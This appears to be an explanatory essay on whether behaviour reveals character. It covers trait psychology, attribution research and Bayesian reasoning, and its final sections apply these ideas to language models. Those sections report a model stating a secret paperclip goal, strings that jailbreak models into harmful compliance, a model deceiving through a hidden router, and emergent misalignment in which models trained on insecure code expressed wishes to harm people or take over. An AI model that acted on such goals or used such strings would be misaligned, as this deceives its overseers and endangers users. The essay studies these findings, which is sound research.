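| A summary of behaviour | His score rises, but nothing follows about his other behaviour |

The network prediction depends on the direction of the links. If liking people leads to liking parties but not the reverse, taking the man to parties will not make him like people. It will if he meets people there and comes to enjoy their company.

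The test is hard because a real intervention rarely changes only one behaviour. Weekly parties might make the man more confident, and confidence could be part of the common cause. His other behaviour would then change even if the latent-variable account were right. Aristotle thought that people become just by doing just acts, which adds a causal arrow from behaviour back to character. A convincing experiment would have to measure which behaviour changed first and rule out a change in the common cause.

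Correlations from a questionnaire given once don't show whether character causes action or summarizes it. Schimmack and Gere (2012), in *The Utility of Network Analysis for Personality Psychology*, object that network analysis is descriptive, cannot test causal hypotheses, and leaves out influences from outside the network, including dispositions. They recommend structural equation modelling, which lets researchers specify hidden causes, called latent variables, and check the correlations they imply, though this method needs causal assumptions of its own. Psychologists were still arguing about latent variables in the 2020s. Replication Index's *Attack on the Pseudometricians* (2024) defends them against a prominent personality psychologist who had compared them to the Easter bunny.

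### Consistent averages and inconsistent acts

Both accounts assume there is a pattern to explain, but Mischel (1968) questioned how strong it is. Researchers since the 1920s had tried to show that a child who was more honest or conscientious than others in one situation would also be so in the next. Mischel found that correlations between behaviour in different situations, or between a personality test and behaviour, rarely exceeded about 0.30. The psychologist Richard Nisbett later raised the estimated ceiling to 0.40. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, describes how situationists took such figures as evidence that traits are of little use for predicting behaviour.

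A correlation of 0.30 is weak for a single comparison. If behaviour follows a normal distribution and one of two people is friendlier at work, the chance that the same person is also friendlier at a family dinner is about 60 percent, compared with 50 percent by chance.

In 1979 Seymour Epstein showed that one day's record of a person's feelings and behaviour was a poor guide to another day's, but averages over many days were highly stable. He had people keep records over several weeks, and also used observers' ratings and objective measures.

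The mathematics explains how both findings can be true. Let r be the correlation between any two acts by the same person. The correlation between an average of k acts and an average of k new ones is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r),

whereas the correlation between an average of k acts and one new act is

r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r).

The table shows the results when r is 0.30.

| Acts observed | Correlation with the average of as many new acts | Correlation with one new act |
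|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| 30 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.55 |

In this example, lasting differences between people account for 30 percent of the variation in single acts, and moods, accidents and circumstances account for the other 70 percent. These largely cancel out in an average over many acts, but not in a single act. Someone who knew the clerk's character perfectly could therefore predict how many evenings she will stay late this year much better than whether she will stay tonight.

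The calculation assumes that all pairs of acts correlate equally, and Mischel's side challenged Epstein on this point. A boy's average behaviour over thirty lunch breaks predicts his next thirty well, but may be a poor guide to how he behaves in class. To predict his behaviour in general, one has to average over different situations, which hides the differences between them. One boy may be aggressive when other children tease him and calm when adults scold him, while another does the reverse. They could have the same average, and each could repeat his own pattern for years. Looking back on his book four decades later, Mischel wrote that researchers "had been looking in the wrong places" for the coherence of personality. He came to look for it in patterns like these.

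William Fleeson proposed in 2001 that a trait is a distribution of momentary states. In his studies, people reported several times a day for two or three weeks how talkative, hard-working or friendly they had just been. Each person's reports varied widely, but their average hardly changed from one week to another. Fleeson and Gallagher later combined fifteen such studies, with almost 500 people and more than 20,000 reports. Correlations between questionnaire scores and people's average behaviour ranged from 0.42 to 0.56. According to *How Stable, Really?*, the scores also predicted behaviour at randomly chosen moments. But behaviour varied more within people than between them, so even a person's true average would account for less than half of the variation in single reports. *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?* notes that, in research on younger people, how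 much a person's behaviour varies is also fairly stable.

A distribution of states is a summary and doesn't explain why the clerk's differs from her neighbour's. In *Whole trait theory*, Fleeson and Jayawickreme (2015) therefore divide a trait into a descriptive part, which is the distribution, and an explanatory part, which is the mental processes that produce it, such as a person's goals and how she interprets a situation. This seems the most sensible answer to the sceptic because it does not treat the description as a cause. Most of the work remains, however, because researchers still have to find these processes and show that changing them changes the distribution.

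### Large studies of what traits predict

Recent large studies leave little doubt that trait scores predict important life outcomes. In *How Replicable Are Links Between Personality Traits and Consequential Life Outcomes?* (2019), Christopher Soto retested 78 published associations, usually with about 1,500 people. He found the expected association in 87 percent of attempts, and the new effects were typically 77 percent as strong as the originals.

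Emorie Beck and Joshua Jackson (2022), in *A Mega-Analysis of Personality Prediction*, combined data on 171,395 people from ten long-running surveys. They matched people who had similar backgrounds but different personalities, and found that many traits still predicted later health, work and relationship outcomes. Matching makes it less likely that differences in background explain the predictions, but it can only account for background variables that the surveys recorded. The study also doesn't show whether a trait score measures one cause or summarizes many.

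Most of this evidence relies on self-reports. Someone who thinks of herself as kind may exaggerate both her kindness in general and how kind she has been today, which would make the two agree too well. *Who Lies?* (2018), by Daniel Heck and colleagues, is more convincing in this respect because it looked at lying for money. In 16 studies with 5,002 participants, each person had one chance to earn more by lying about the outcome of something like a private dice roll. Researchers couldn't tell who had lied, but they could estimate the rate of lying from how often people reported winning. People who scored higher on a scale of honesty and humility lied considerably less. The trait therefore predicted a single dishonest act to a useful degree, although all participants faced much the same temptation.

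### The philosophical challenge to character

Virtue ethics, the tradition that goes back to Aristotle, judges a life largely by the person's character. In this tradition, an honest person has a firm disposition to tell the truth for the right reasons, even when lying would be convenient. Gilbert Harman (1999), in *Moral Philosophy Meets Social Psychology*, argued that social psychology gives no good evidence for such dispositions and that there may be no such thing as character. In his view, people believe in character because they routinely overlook the situation when they explain others' actions.

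John Doris developed the challenge at length in *Lack of Character* (2002). He accepts that people have "local" traits, such as honesty in examinations, which can last for years, but thinks that few people have "global" traits, such as honesty wherever it matters. In one of the experiments behind this view, in 1973, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent seminary students to another building to give a talk, and each passed a man slumped in a doorway on the way. Of those who had time to spare, 63 percent offered help, compared with 10 percent of those who believed they were late. In another study, 14 of 16 people who had just found a coin in a public telephone helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, compared with 1 of 25 who had found nothing. This result is much less secure because later attempts to repeat it found no such effect.

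The seminary experiment shows that hurry strongly affects helping, but it can't rule out an effect of character, because Darley and Batson observed each student only once. Suppose half of the students would help 90 percent of the time when they were not in a hurry and 18 percent when they were, while the other half would help 36 and 2 percent of the time. The averages would be 63 and 10 percent, as in the experiment, even though the first group was more helpful in both situations. If every student helped 63 percent of the time when not in a hurry and 10 percent when in one, the averages would be the same. David Funder and Daniel Ozer calculated in 1983 that the effects of the situation in several famous experiments, including this one, amounted to correlations of about 0.4. Anyone who dismisses traits because a correlation of 0.4 is too low would therefore have to dismiss situations as well.

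But this reply doesn't show that people have virtues as Aristotle understood them. In the invented example, even the more helpful students usually walk past a man in trouble when they are late. A high average doesn't show virtue in this sense either. A person who returns most of the wallets he finds may be more honest than his neighbours, but few people would call him an honest man if he kept the rest.

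Virtue ethicists have therefore questioned what the experiments measured. Gopal Sreenivasan (2002), in *Errors about Errors*, discusses the studies of schoolchildren from the 1920s, in which one test of honesty was whether a child would pocket some coins left on a table. A child who believed in "finders keepers" might take the coins without thinking it dishonest, yet refuse to cheat in class. The researchers would record this as inconsistency, though the child was following his own idea of honesty in both cases. Rachana Kamtekar (2004) similarly argues that character lies in how a person weighs all her reasons together. A seminary student might hurry past because he has promised to help others who are waiting, in which case one concern has outweighed another.

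These objections fit a definition of character as a disposition to act for certain reasons. They also make character harder to test, because almost any seemingly inconsistent behaviour could fit some set of reasons. To support the claim that the child was following his own idea of honesty, a researcher would have to find out what he thought before he saw the coins, and then predict which temptations he would resist.

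Another reply is that Aristotle never expected virtue to be common, so experiments in which most people behave badly do not count against his view. Doris answers that an ideal almost nobody can reach is of limited use as a guide to action. In his example, a flirtatious colleague invites someone to dinner while her spouse is away. She may accept, trusting her character to keep her faithful, but Doris would advise her to decline.

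## How the same action can come from different characters

If situations are as powerful as Doris thinks, people with very different characters will often act alike. What we can infer about a person from an action then depends on what others would have done in the same situation.

### A customer with too much change

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cashier sometimes gives customers too much change. Sixty percent of customers are honest and return the excess 95 percent of the time, whether or not anyone is watching (the rest of the time they don't notice the mistake). The other 40 percent return it 90 percent of the time when someone is watching and 20 percent of the time when nobody is.

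Someone who knows nothing about the individual customers can simply forecast "returns it" for all of them. When someone is watching, this forecast is right 93 percent of the time:

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.93.

When nobody is watching, it is right only 65 percent of the time:

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.65.

Inferring a customer's character from the return is the anticausal task, and it requires Bayes' rule. If someone was watching,

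P(honest | returned) = (0.6 × 0.95)/0.93 = 0.61,

so the return raises the probability of honesty from 60 percent to only 61 percent. If nobody was watching, the denominator is 0.65 and the probability rises to 88 percent.

| | Someone watching | Nobody watching |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the forecast "returns it" | 93% | 65% |
| Probability of honesty after one return | 61% | 88% |
| Probability of honesty after ten returns | 72% | over 99% |
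| Probability of honesty after keeping the money once | 43% | 9% |

Each watched return multiplies the odds that a customer is honest by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, while each unwatched return multiplies them by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. Assuming that what a customer does on one occasion doesn't affect the next, it would take 29 watched returns to raise the probability of honesty as much as one unwatched return.

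Behaviour is easiest to predict and reveals least about character when the situation makes everyone act alike. A forecaster may therefore be right 93 percent of the time without knowing anything about the customers. Even knowing each customer's character would not improve the forecasts while someone is watching, because "returns it" is the best guess for both groups. With nobody watching, that knowledge would raise the accuracy from 65 to 89 percent.

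How much behaviour reveals about character depends on how differently the two groups behave, not on how unpredictable they are. If both groups tossed a coin to decide whether to return the money, their behaviour would be as hard to predict as possible but would reveal nothing about character.

The same is true if the shopkeeper estimates the share of honest customers from the overall rate of returns, as in the correction for label shift. A one-percentage-point error in that rate changes her estimate by 20 points when someone is watching, but by only about 1.3 points when nobody is.

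### Explaining away

Suppose an observer learns that a customer returned the money but not whether anyone was watching. If someone watches half of all transactions, whoever the customer is, then 79 percent of customers return the money, and the probability that this one is honest is 0.57/0.79, or 72 percent. If the observer then learns that a security guard was standing by the till, the probability falls to 61 percent. Almost anyone would return the money with a guard there, so there is less reason to think that this customer is honest.

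This is an example of explaining away, in which the probability of one cause of an observed effect falls once another sufficient cause is known. Honesty and the guard's presence are unrelated among customers in general, but they are related among customers who returned the money, because a less honest customer usually returns it only when watched. If the observer learned that a customer who returned the money was not honest, the probability that someone had been watching would rise from 59 to 82 percent.

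For any action A and situation S, the odds of honesty are

P(honest | A, S)/P(not honest | A, S) = [P(honest)/P(not honest)] × [P(A | honest, S)/P(A | not honest, S)],

provided that both groups are equally likely to be in the situation. Explaining away is complete only when the last fraction equals 1, which means that the situation makes both groups equally likely to act in this way. With the guard present it is 1.06, so the action is very weak evidence of honesty but still some evidence.

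The social psychologist Harold Kelley called this kind of reasoning discounting. He recognised that it does not apply when an effect needs several causes together. For example, if pupils must be both clever and hard-working to pass an exam, learning that a pupil who passed worked hard is no reason to think she is less clever.

### Judging the author of an assigned essay

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, tested whether people discount in this way. In the first experiment, 51 students at Duke University each read a short essay about Fidel Castro's Cuba, which they believed was another student's exam answer. Depending on the essay, the exam question had told the writer to defend Castro's Cuba, criticise it or choose a side. The readers then estimated the writer's real attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour).

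In the second experiment, the essay was an opening speech for a college debate, and either the author or the team's adviser had chosen the side. The table gives the readers' average estimates in both experiments.

| Who chose the side | Pro-Castro text | Anti-Castro text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author (exam) | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| Exam question | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |
| Author (debate) | 57.7 | 22.9 | 34.8 |
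| Team's adviser | 41.3 | 23.7 | 17.6 |

Readers did allow for the author's lack of choice, since it halved the gap. But if they had thought that anyone would write whatever the instructions demanded, there should have been no gap. Jones and Harris concluded that people take the situation into account, though perhaps less than a rational analysis would require.

Readers in the debate experiment recognized that an assigned speech left its author little choice. Those who read an assigned pro-Castro speech rated the author's freedom at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. Some readers first had to write an assigned speech themselves, but this made no consistent difference to their estimates of the author's attitude. Estimates varied far more among readers of the assigned pro-Castro exam answer, with a standard deviation of about 12 points, compared with about 4 or less in the other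 groups. Some of these readers apparently disregarded the essay, while others took it almost at face value.

Jones and Harris considered whether the readers' inferences might have been reasonable. The readers might have thought that an author who hated Castro could have refused the assignment, or that only a sympathiser would know so many arguments in Castro's favour. To address the second possibility, Jones and Harris ran a third experiment with recorded speeches about racial segregation and made it clear to listeners that the speaker had received a list of ready-made arguments. Listeners still attributed very different attitudes to speakers on opposite sides, even when the speakers had no choice.

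*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated 28 published findings with 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories, and only about half held up. According to Medical Xpress (2018), one that replicated reliably was correspondence bias, the tendency to attribute behaviour to the person rather than the situation. FORRT's database of repeated studies includes an entry for this replication, *Cultural variation in correspondence bias*, which reports that participants again based their view of an essay writer's attitude partly on what the writer had done.

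### Why people walked past a man in a doorway

The essay experiments measured how people judge others, while *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (Darley and Batson, 1973) measured how much an inconspicuous feature of a situation can change what people do. Among the seminary students in its experiment, 63 percent helped when they had time to spare, 45 percent when an assistant told them to go straight over, and 10 percent when they were late.

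The experiment had only 40 participants, and the percentages correspond to 5 of 8 students with time to spare, 10 of 22 in the intermediate group and 1 of 10 who were late. It seems to have no published direct replication, so the exact percentages deserve less trust than the results on assigned essays.

Some of the students were on their way to give a talk about the Good Samaritan, the traveller in the Bible who helps an injured man after others have passed him by. Of these, 53 percent helped, compared with 29 percent of those whose talk was about careers. The difference was not statistically significant, but an experiment with 40 people could easily miss a real effect of this size. Questionnaires about the students' religious motives did not predict who would help either, but the small sample could also have hidden a real relationship here, and religious motives are not a measure of kindness.

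The interviews afterwards are more useful for understanding character. Almost all the students who had hurried past said, on reflection, that the man might have needed help, but some had not realized this as they passed. Others had apparently decided not to stop and arrived looking anxious. These students were hurrying because the experimenter was relying on them, and Darley and Batson blame "conflict, rather than callousness" for their failure to stop. An observer in the alley would have seen the same action in each case.

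Whether a student is in a hurry changes how much we can infer about his character from whether he helps. In the previous section's invented example, the more helpful half of the students help 90 percent of the time when they have time to spare and 18 percent when they are late. The other half help 36 percent and 2 percent of the time, respectively. If a student with time to spare walks past, the probability that he belongs to the more helpful half falls from 50 to 14 percent. If he is late, it falls only to 46 percent. Stopping is stronger evidence of helpfulness when he is late, since it raises the probability to 90 percent, compared with 71 percent when he has time to spare.

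An observer can make this allowance only if they know the student was in a hurry. A security guard is easy to see, but nothing in the alley showed which students were late.

### Comparing people, situations and occasions

Kelley proposed that an observer who can compare several cases of someone's behaviour should look for the possible cause that varies along with the behaviour. Saylor Academy's *Attribution Theory* describes the three kinds of evidence involved. Consensus is the extent to which other people do the same in a similar situation. Distinctiveness is the extent to which the person does it only in that situation, and consistency is the extent to which she does it every time the situation occurs.

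The clerk who stays at the office until 9 p.m. shows how the comparisons work.

| Comparison | Evidence that the cause lies in the clerk | Evidence that it lies in the manager's presence |
|---|---|---|
| Other people (consensus) | Her colleagues go home at 5 p.m. | Her colleagues stay late too |
| Other situations (distinctiveness) | She also stays when the manager is away | She leaves on time when the manager is away |
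| Other occasions (consistency) | She stays on most evenings | She stays whenever the manager is there |

If she stayed late only once, the cause was probably something temporary, such as a deadline.

The shop example shows why it helps to compare a customer's behavior when watched and unwatched. After five watched returns, the probability that a customer is honest is only 66 percent. If the same customer then keeps the money when nobody is watching, the probability falls to 11 percent. Another hundred watched transactions would be a poor substitute for that comparison, especially if the observer were slightly wrong about how often each group returns money. Suppose less honest customers return money 95 percent of the time when watched, but the observer believes the figure is 90 percent. If a less honest customer returned the money on 95 of 100 watched occasions, the observer would calculate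 an 89 percent probability that the customer was honest.

Kelley's rule can also mislead, because it relies on correlations and people partly choose their situations. A dedicated clerk might seek out demanding managers and leave early when she works for anyone else, because she finds that work pointless. Her behaviour would then vary with the manager, but her dedication would still be part of the cause. Moving clerks between managers at random would be an intervention, and would show what difference the managers make.

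In *The How and What of Why*, McArthur (1972) tested whether people follow the rule. Participants read about 16 responses by other people, including emotions, opinions and accomplishments, with information that made consensus, distinctiveness and consistency high or low. They then said what caused each response. According to Simply Psychology's *Attribution Theory*, people use consensus the least. In the shop, they would pay too little attention to the fact that nearly everyone returns the money when someone is watching.

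### Whether observers overestimate character

Lee Ross argued in 1977 that such mistakes are systematic, and that people attribute behaviour mostly to character and underestimate the influence of the situation. He called this the fundamental attribution error, and the results on assigned essays became the standard evidence for it. Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the "Bias" in "The Correspondence Bias"*, reply that we should expect those results from an unbiased observer who thinks that situations influence behaviour without fully determining it. An earlier version of the argument appeared in *The "Fundamental Attribution Error" is rational in an uncertain world*.

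Their main example is a museum visitor who puts money in a donation jar while an attendant watches. If a is the probability that the visitor donates, then

log(a/(1 − a)) = s + d,

where s is the strength of the situation and d is the visitor's disposition, in this case generosity. Both can be negative. With no pressure (s = 0), a visitor with d = 1 donates 73 percent of the time. If an attendant adds 1.5 to s, the figure rises to 92 percent.

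An observer who knows s and sees a donation can use Bayes' rule to estimate d. Walker and colleagues assume that d has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among visitors. The estimate is 0.39 after a donation without pressure, 0.75 if the museum has made donating difficult (s = −3), and 0.08 if the attendant has pleaded for money (s = 3). The estimate gets close to zero under strong pressure but reaches zero only if the pressure would make everyone donate.

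In a 1995 study by Morris and Larrick, participants estimated on average that 85 percent of people would write an essay when told to. In a 1980 experiment by Sherman, only about 67 percent of students agreed to write in favour of a controversial policy. If some opponents refuse, supporters will be overrepresented among those who write the essay, so a reader should conclude that its author is somewhat more likely than average to be a supporter.

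Observers also make the opposite "mistake" of inferring outside pressure when they already know that a person's attitude fits the action. This is harder to reconcile with a bias towards character. In a 1982 experiment by Quattrone, readers learned that the writer of an essay on legalising marijuana already held the view it expressed, but they still inferred that the experimenter had pressured the writer. A Bayesian observer would do this too, because a known attitude, like a known instruction, usually does not guarantee that someone will write such an essay.

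The Bayesian account also explains why a half-hearted argument can make its author seem insincere. In the debate experiment by Jones and Harris, authors who gave a balanced speech when assigned to defend Castro received an average pro-Castro score of 33, compared with about 40 for those who did so when assigned to attack him. Readers apparently thought that the authors' own opinions had pulled them away from the assigned side.

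These results make it reasonable to infer something about a writer's views from an assigned essay, but perhaps less than people do. Suppose 20 percent of students support Castro, and when told to write a pro-Castro essay, all of the supporters and 85 percent of the others comply. Such an essay should raise the probability that its writer supports Castro from 20 to only 23 percent. People's estimates of the writers' attitudes seem to differ far more between assigned pro-Castro and anti-Castro essays than such a small change would justify, although these estimates are scores on an attitude scale, not probabilities.

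Walker and colleagues get a larger effect by assuming that attitudes vary widely and that 88 percent of people with no preference would comply. Under these assumptions, people who lean the other way would comply only about half the time, which may be true of a voluntary essay but seems low for an exam answer. They acknowledge that the size of the effect depends on such assumptions and that they aim to explain only the general pattern. That pattern is robust, since discounting in their model is nearly complete only if more than 98 percent of people with no preference would comply.

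Comparing the readers' estimates with the writers' real attitudes could settle the matter. Jennings (2010), in *Determining the Internal Consistency of Attitude Attributions*, reports that when researchers did this with essays that participants really wrote under instruction, the readers' estimates were closer to the essays than to the attitudes the writers reported. Jennings also built a Bayesian model of the readers, in which an essay falls somewhere between the writer's attitude and the assigned position, depending on the strength of the instructions. The model fitted the readers' estimates well, but only after Jennings tried several values for that strength. Jennings concludes that people's inferences are consistent with their beliefs about the situation, but that those beliefs are probably wrong.

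The two papers therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Walker and colleagues accept that people may misjudge particular situations, but they object to calling this a basic flaw in social reasoning. They also warn that assuming observers underestimate situations would restate the old bias in mathematical terms without explaining it.

The source of the error may not matter to the person being judged, however. Suppose an observer in the shop reasons perfectly but believes that less honest customers return the money only 70 percent of the time when watched, when the true figure is 90 percent. After one watched return, the observer will put the chance that the customer is honest at 67 percent, instead of the 61 percent that follows from the true figure. After ten watched returns, the estimate will be 97 percent instead of 72 percent.

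### Actions meant to impress the observer

People who know how an observer will judge them can choose their actions accordingly. Suppose the shop starts offering credit to customers who return excess change, because honest people are more likely to repay their debts. The less honest customers now count their change carefully and, when someone is watching, return any excess 99 percent of the time. Honest customers still overlook the excess 5 percent of the time. Seeing a customer return excess change then slightly lowers the probability that the customer is honest, from 60 to 59 percent.

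Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, consider a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Applicants who find this out may contribute more. This will improve their skills if contributing makes people better engineers, but it will only make them look more skilled if good engineers tend to contribute and learn nothing from it.

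The model assumes that a person with features x chooses the change a that maximises

f(x + a) − c(a; x),

where f is the score the company gives and c is the cost of making the change. If Y is the quality the company cares about, such as engineering skill, the improvement that the scoring rule produces is

I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y].

Miller and colleagues say that a rule encourages improvement if I(f) is positive and gaming otherwise. The first term of I(f) is the average skill people would have if they changed their features in response to the rule.

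Miller and colleagues prove that anyone who can reliably design rules that encourage improvement must already be able to tell causes from effects. Imagine a procedure that takes any set of data and any costs, and either produces such a rule or correctly reports that none exists. A researcher could use it to find the direction of cause between two directly connected variables, say contributions and skill:

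1. The researcher treats skill as the quality to improve and sets the costs so that people can afford to change only their contributions.
2. If contributions affect skill, there is a way of changing them that raises average skill, so the procedure produces a rule that rewards it.
3. If skill affects contributions, changing contributions does nothing for skill, and the procedure reports that no rule exists.

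The researcher could work out the direction of every link in a causal graph by repeating this for every connected pair. Observational data alone generally don't contain this information, so it must come from somewhere else, such as experiments or assumptions.

The proof assumes that changing a cause can always improve its effect on average, which holds for a broad class of models with additive noise. The proof applies to a procedure that works for any data and costs, so a particular employer could still find a good rule by luck. Miller and colleagues stress that they have not shown that the problem is unsolvable. A company could run an experiment, such as paying randomly chosen engineers to contribute and then testing their skill.

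Some earlier researchers had avoided the question by assuming that an action has a cost only if it raises the person's true quality, so gaming has none. Miller and colleagues prove, with a similar argument, that constructing such a cost function from data also requires causal knowledge. To assign a cost to practising but none to padding a CV, one must already know that only practising improves the applicant.

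To predict how people will respond to a rule, we need to know how hard each kind of change is for them, as well as which features are causes. An exam score is an effect of knowledge, but rewarding high scores will still lead students to learn more if studying is easier than cheating. Miller and colleagues give a mathematical example in which a rule uses only an effect of the desired quality, yet people improve because the easiest way to raise their score includes changing its cause.

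If a manager promotes whoever stays late, more employees will stay late, but the manager can't tell from their hours whether they have become more dedicated. If staying late is only an effect of dedication, less dedicated employees will start doing it too, and the manager will no longer be able to tell them from their dedicated colleagues. If people become dedicated by acting as dedicated people do, as Aristotle's view of character suggests, the promotions could make some of them more dedicated.

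Watching in secret avoids this problem only if less honest customers don't suspect it, because they respond to their belief that someone is watching. If half of them suspected a hidden camera, an apparently unwatched return would raise the probability of honesty to 72 percent rather than 88. Developers face a similar difficulty when a language model suspects that it is being tested.

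## What a language model's behaviour shows about its character

When a language model apologises for a mistake, a reader may conclude that it is conscientious. The reader is inferring a cause from its effect, using a rule learned from people, whose apologies often come from regret. But a language model learned to write by predicting the words of a vast number of authors, so its apology may have a different cause.

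Developers also need to know what behaviour implies about character, because training a model on examples of one kind of behaviour can change it in ways that don't appear in the examples. It is much as if the model had inferred what sort of person would behave like that.

### Predicting anger and being angry

In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict what each drunk in a bar will say. She has to learn them as individuals, just as a language model has to predict particular authors rather than an average one. Nobody would expect learning this to make her drunk. If asked to act out her prediction for one of them, she would slur her words but stay sober.

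Training adjusts a network to improve its predictions, so the thought experiment also includes someone who constantly adjusts the actress's brain for the same purpose. This would probably not make her drunk either. A drunk actress would think less clearly and might confuse Alice with Carol. Her predictions would get worse, so whoever was adjusting her brain would learn to avoid that kind of change.

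A model that can predict how Alice behaves when she is angry can also imitate her, but on this argument neither predicting nor imitating her makes the model angry. People often predict how an angry friend will behave by letting themselves feel some of the anger. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this works because people have similar brains, so each can use her own as a template for someone else's, whereas a network can't take this shortcut because it starts out with nothing like a human brain. They add that efficient reasoning about a complicated event seldom involves simulating it in detail, and that a predictor that does simulate something doesn't usually become that thing.

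The argument is a good reason not to infer that a language model feels angry from its angry words. In people, anger is part of the mechanism that produces such words. If a different mechanism produces them in the model, a rule for inferring anger from words that works well for people may fail for the model, and correcting for how common anger is would not fix it.

Drunkenness is a convenient example, however, because it impairs the skill that training rewards, which is predicting text. Patience or honesty wouldn't obviously make a network worse at this, but having only one character would, because the network also has to predict what impatient and dishonest people write. Developers later train the network to give one sort of reply nearly all the time, which makes having a single character less of a handicap.

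Character, in the sense of a lasting disposition to act for certain reasons, may not require feelings either. Suppose an actress plays a nurse on a real ward and gives patients real medicine. Whether she feels a nurse's concern matters less to the patients than whether she will keep giving them the right medicine when nobody is checking. That depends on whether she has aims of her own that could make her abandon the role.

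Yudkowsky and Soares think that what lies behind a model's human-like "mask" is unknown and not very human. They expect that a model trained only on humanity's kindest words would be giving a performance, however moving. The actress argument does not establish this, because it shows only that the performer can differ from the role. They close with the more modest claim that anyone who thinks training a model to act like a person makes it resemble one inside needs a further argument.

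### Characters learned from text

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) supply part of such an argument in *The Persona Selection Model*. They work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and credit the basic idea to several earlier writers. They argue that a network can predict text well only if it learns about the people in it. In one of their example stories, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. To continue the story, the network has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows.

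The network thus learns to write for many characters, or personas, both real and fictional. Developers later train it on conversations between a user and an assistant. According to Marks and colleagues, this training selects and refines one character, which they call the Assistant, and the finished system's behaviour depends largely on the Assistant's traits. They attribute goals and beliefs to the Assistant, but not necessarily to the network, just as a reader can discuss David's ambition without assuming that the novelist shares it.

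Some evidence that the Assistant is a character assembled from human text comes from odd behaviour that developers had no reason to train. Claude Sonnet 4.5, explaining why people crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes wrote as if it were panicking while it played Pokémon, and its decisions seemed to get worse when it did.

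In another test, researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning for it with words about not revealing a secret goal. The model went on to write that the goal was making paperclips, a standard example in stories about AI taking over the world. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training gave Claude this goal. More likely, the model produced a goal that suited the kind of character who would keep one secret. A model's confession, like its politeness, can therefore be poor evidence of its aims.

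Studies of activity inside networks are stronger evidence because they include interventions. Researchers can identify patterns of activity that appear when a network processes text about sarcastic, secretive or flattering people. When Templeton and colleagues (2024) added one of these patterns while the Assistant was replying, the Assistant showed the trait. Lu and colleagues (2025) found a pattern that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters. The same pattern existed before assistant training, when it seemed to represent similar human characters.

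These experiments support the claim that networks use what they learned about people to produce the Assistant. They do not refute the actress argument, because an actress playing a drunk also uses what she knows about drunks, and changing that knowledge would change her performance. Marks and colleagues also warn that researchers may recognise patterns learned from human text more easily than patterns that arise later, so the evidence may make their theory look stronger than it is.

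Some behaviour doesn't suit any character. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it reasoned that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then apologised and reversed its answer. Certain meaningless strings of text can make models comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to the network's limited ability to portray the Assistant. Likewise, an author who believes that water boils at 50°C may write a character who makes the same mistake but should know better. This explanation is plausible in each case, but it makes the theory hard to test, because its proponents can attribute human-like behaviour to the character and everything else to a poor portrayal.

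### What may lie behind the character

Marks and colleagues leave open whether all of a system's goal-directed behaviour comes from the Assistant. They describe several possibilities, some of which could be true together. The "shoggoth" in the table is an alien creature that people use as a metaphor for the network behind the Assistant.

| View | What lies behind the Assistant | Does knowing the Assistant's character suffice to predict the system? |
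|---|---|---|
| Operating system | A network without goals, which runs characters as a computer runs programs | Yes |
| Router | A simple mechanism that chooses which character appears, and whose choices may serve a goal that none of the characters has | Not always |
| Actor | Another human-like character, who plays the Assistant | Only if the actor never distorts the role |
| Narrative | A story in which the Assistant might later become corrupt | Not always |
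| Shoggoth | A network with goals of its own, which may be alien | No |

On the router view, a system could deceive people without any character lying. Suppose developers train a network to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to portray Alice, who knows what happened and lies about it. Or it might usually portray Alice but switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever someone mentions those Olympics. The network would give the same answers in both cases, but Bob's denials would be honest.

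In one experiment, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation format. The model treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file. They see this as evidence against strong versions of the shoggoth view, because outside conversations the network normally shows no more sign of stable goals than it did before assistant training.

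In one test, a user's message described tossing a coin to choose between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer, such as calculating the odds of a dice roll, and one it tends to avoid, such as planning to poison a city's water. The network had to continue the message by filling in how the coin landed. In this example, it produced the result that led to the preferred task 88 percent of the time and the other result 1 percent of the time. The preference appeared across many variants, whereas the same network before assistant training typically gave each result a probability of about 50 percent.

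The Assistant's preferences influenced the text even though the Assistant was not writing at that point. The network may have acquired those preferences itself, it may have learned to predict outcomes the Assistant would like, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to other characters. Marks and colleagues do not think the evidence shows which explanation is correct.

Marks and colleagues consider it plausible that their theory will become less useful as language models are trained with more reinforcement learning. Networks can learn to play Go at a superhuman level by reinforcement learning alone, without any human character to draw on, so a large increase in this training could give language models goals that belong to no character. Marks and colleagues had not found their theory becoming less useful during 2025, when such training grew substantially.

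### Training on insecure code

The persona selection model also predicts that training on an example response will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would respond that way.

Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer simple programming requests with code that contained security flaws. The models then expressed wishes to harm people or take over the world, although the training examples had nothing to do with either. Researchers call this spread from narrow training to unrelated behaviour emergent misalignment. In control experiments where the requests gave an innocent reason for wanting insecure code, the same kind of training led to less misconduct elsewhere.

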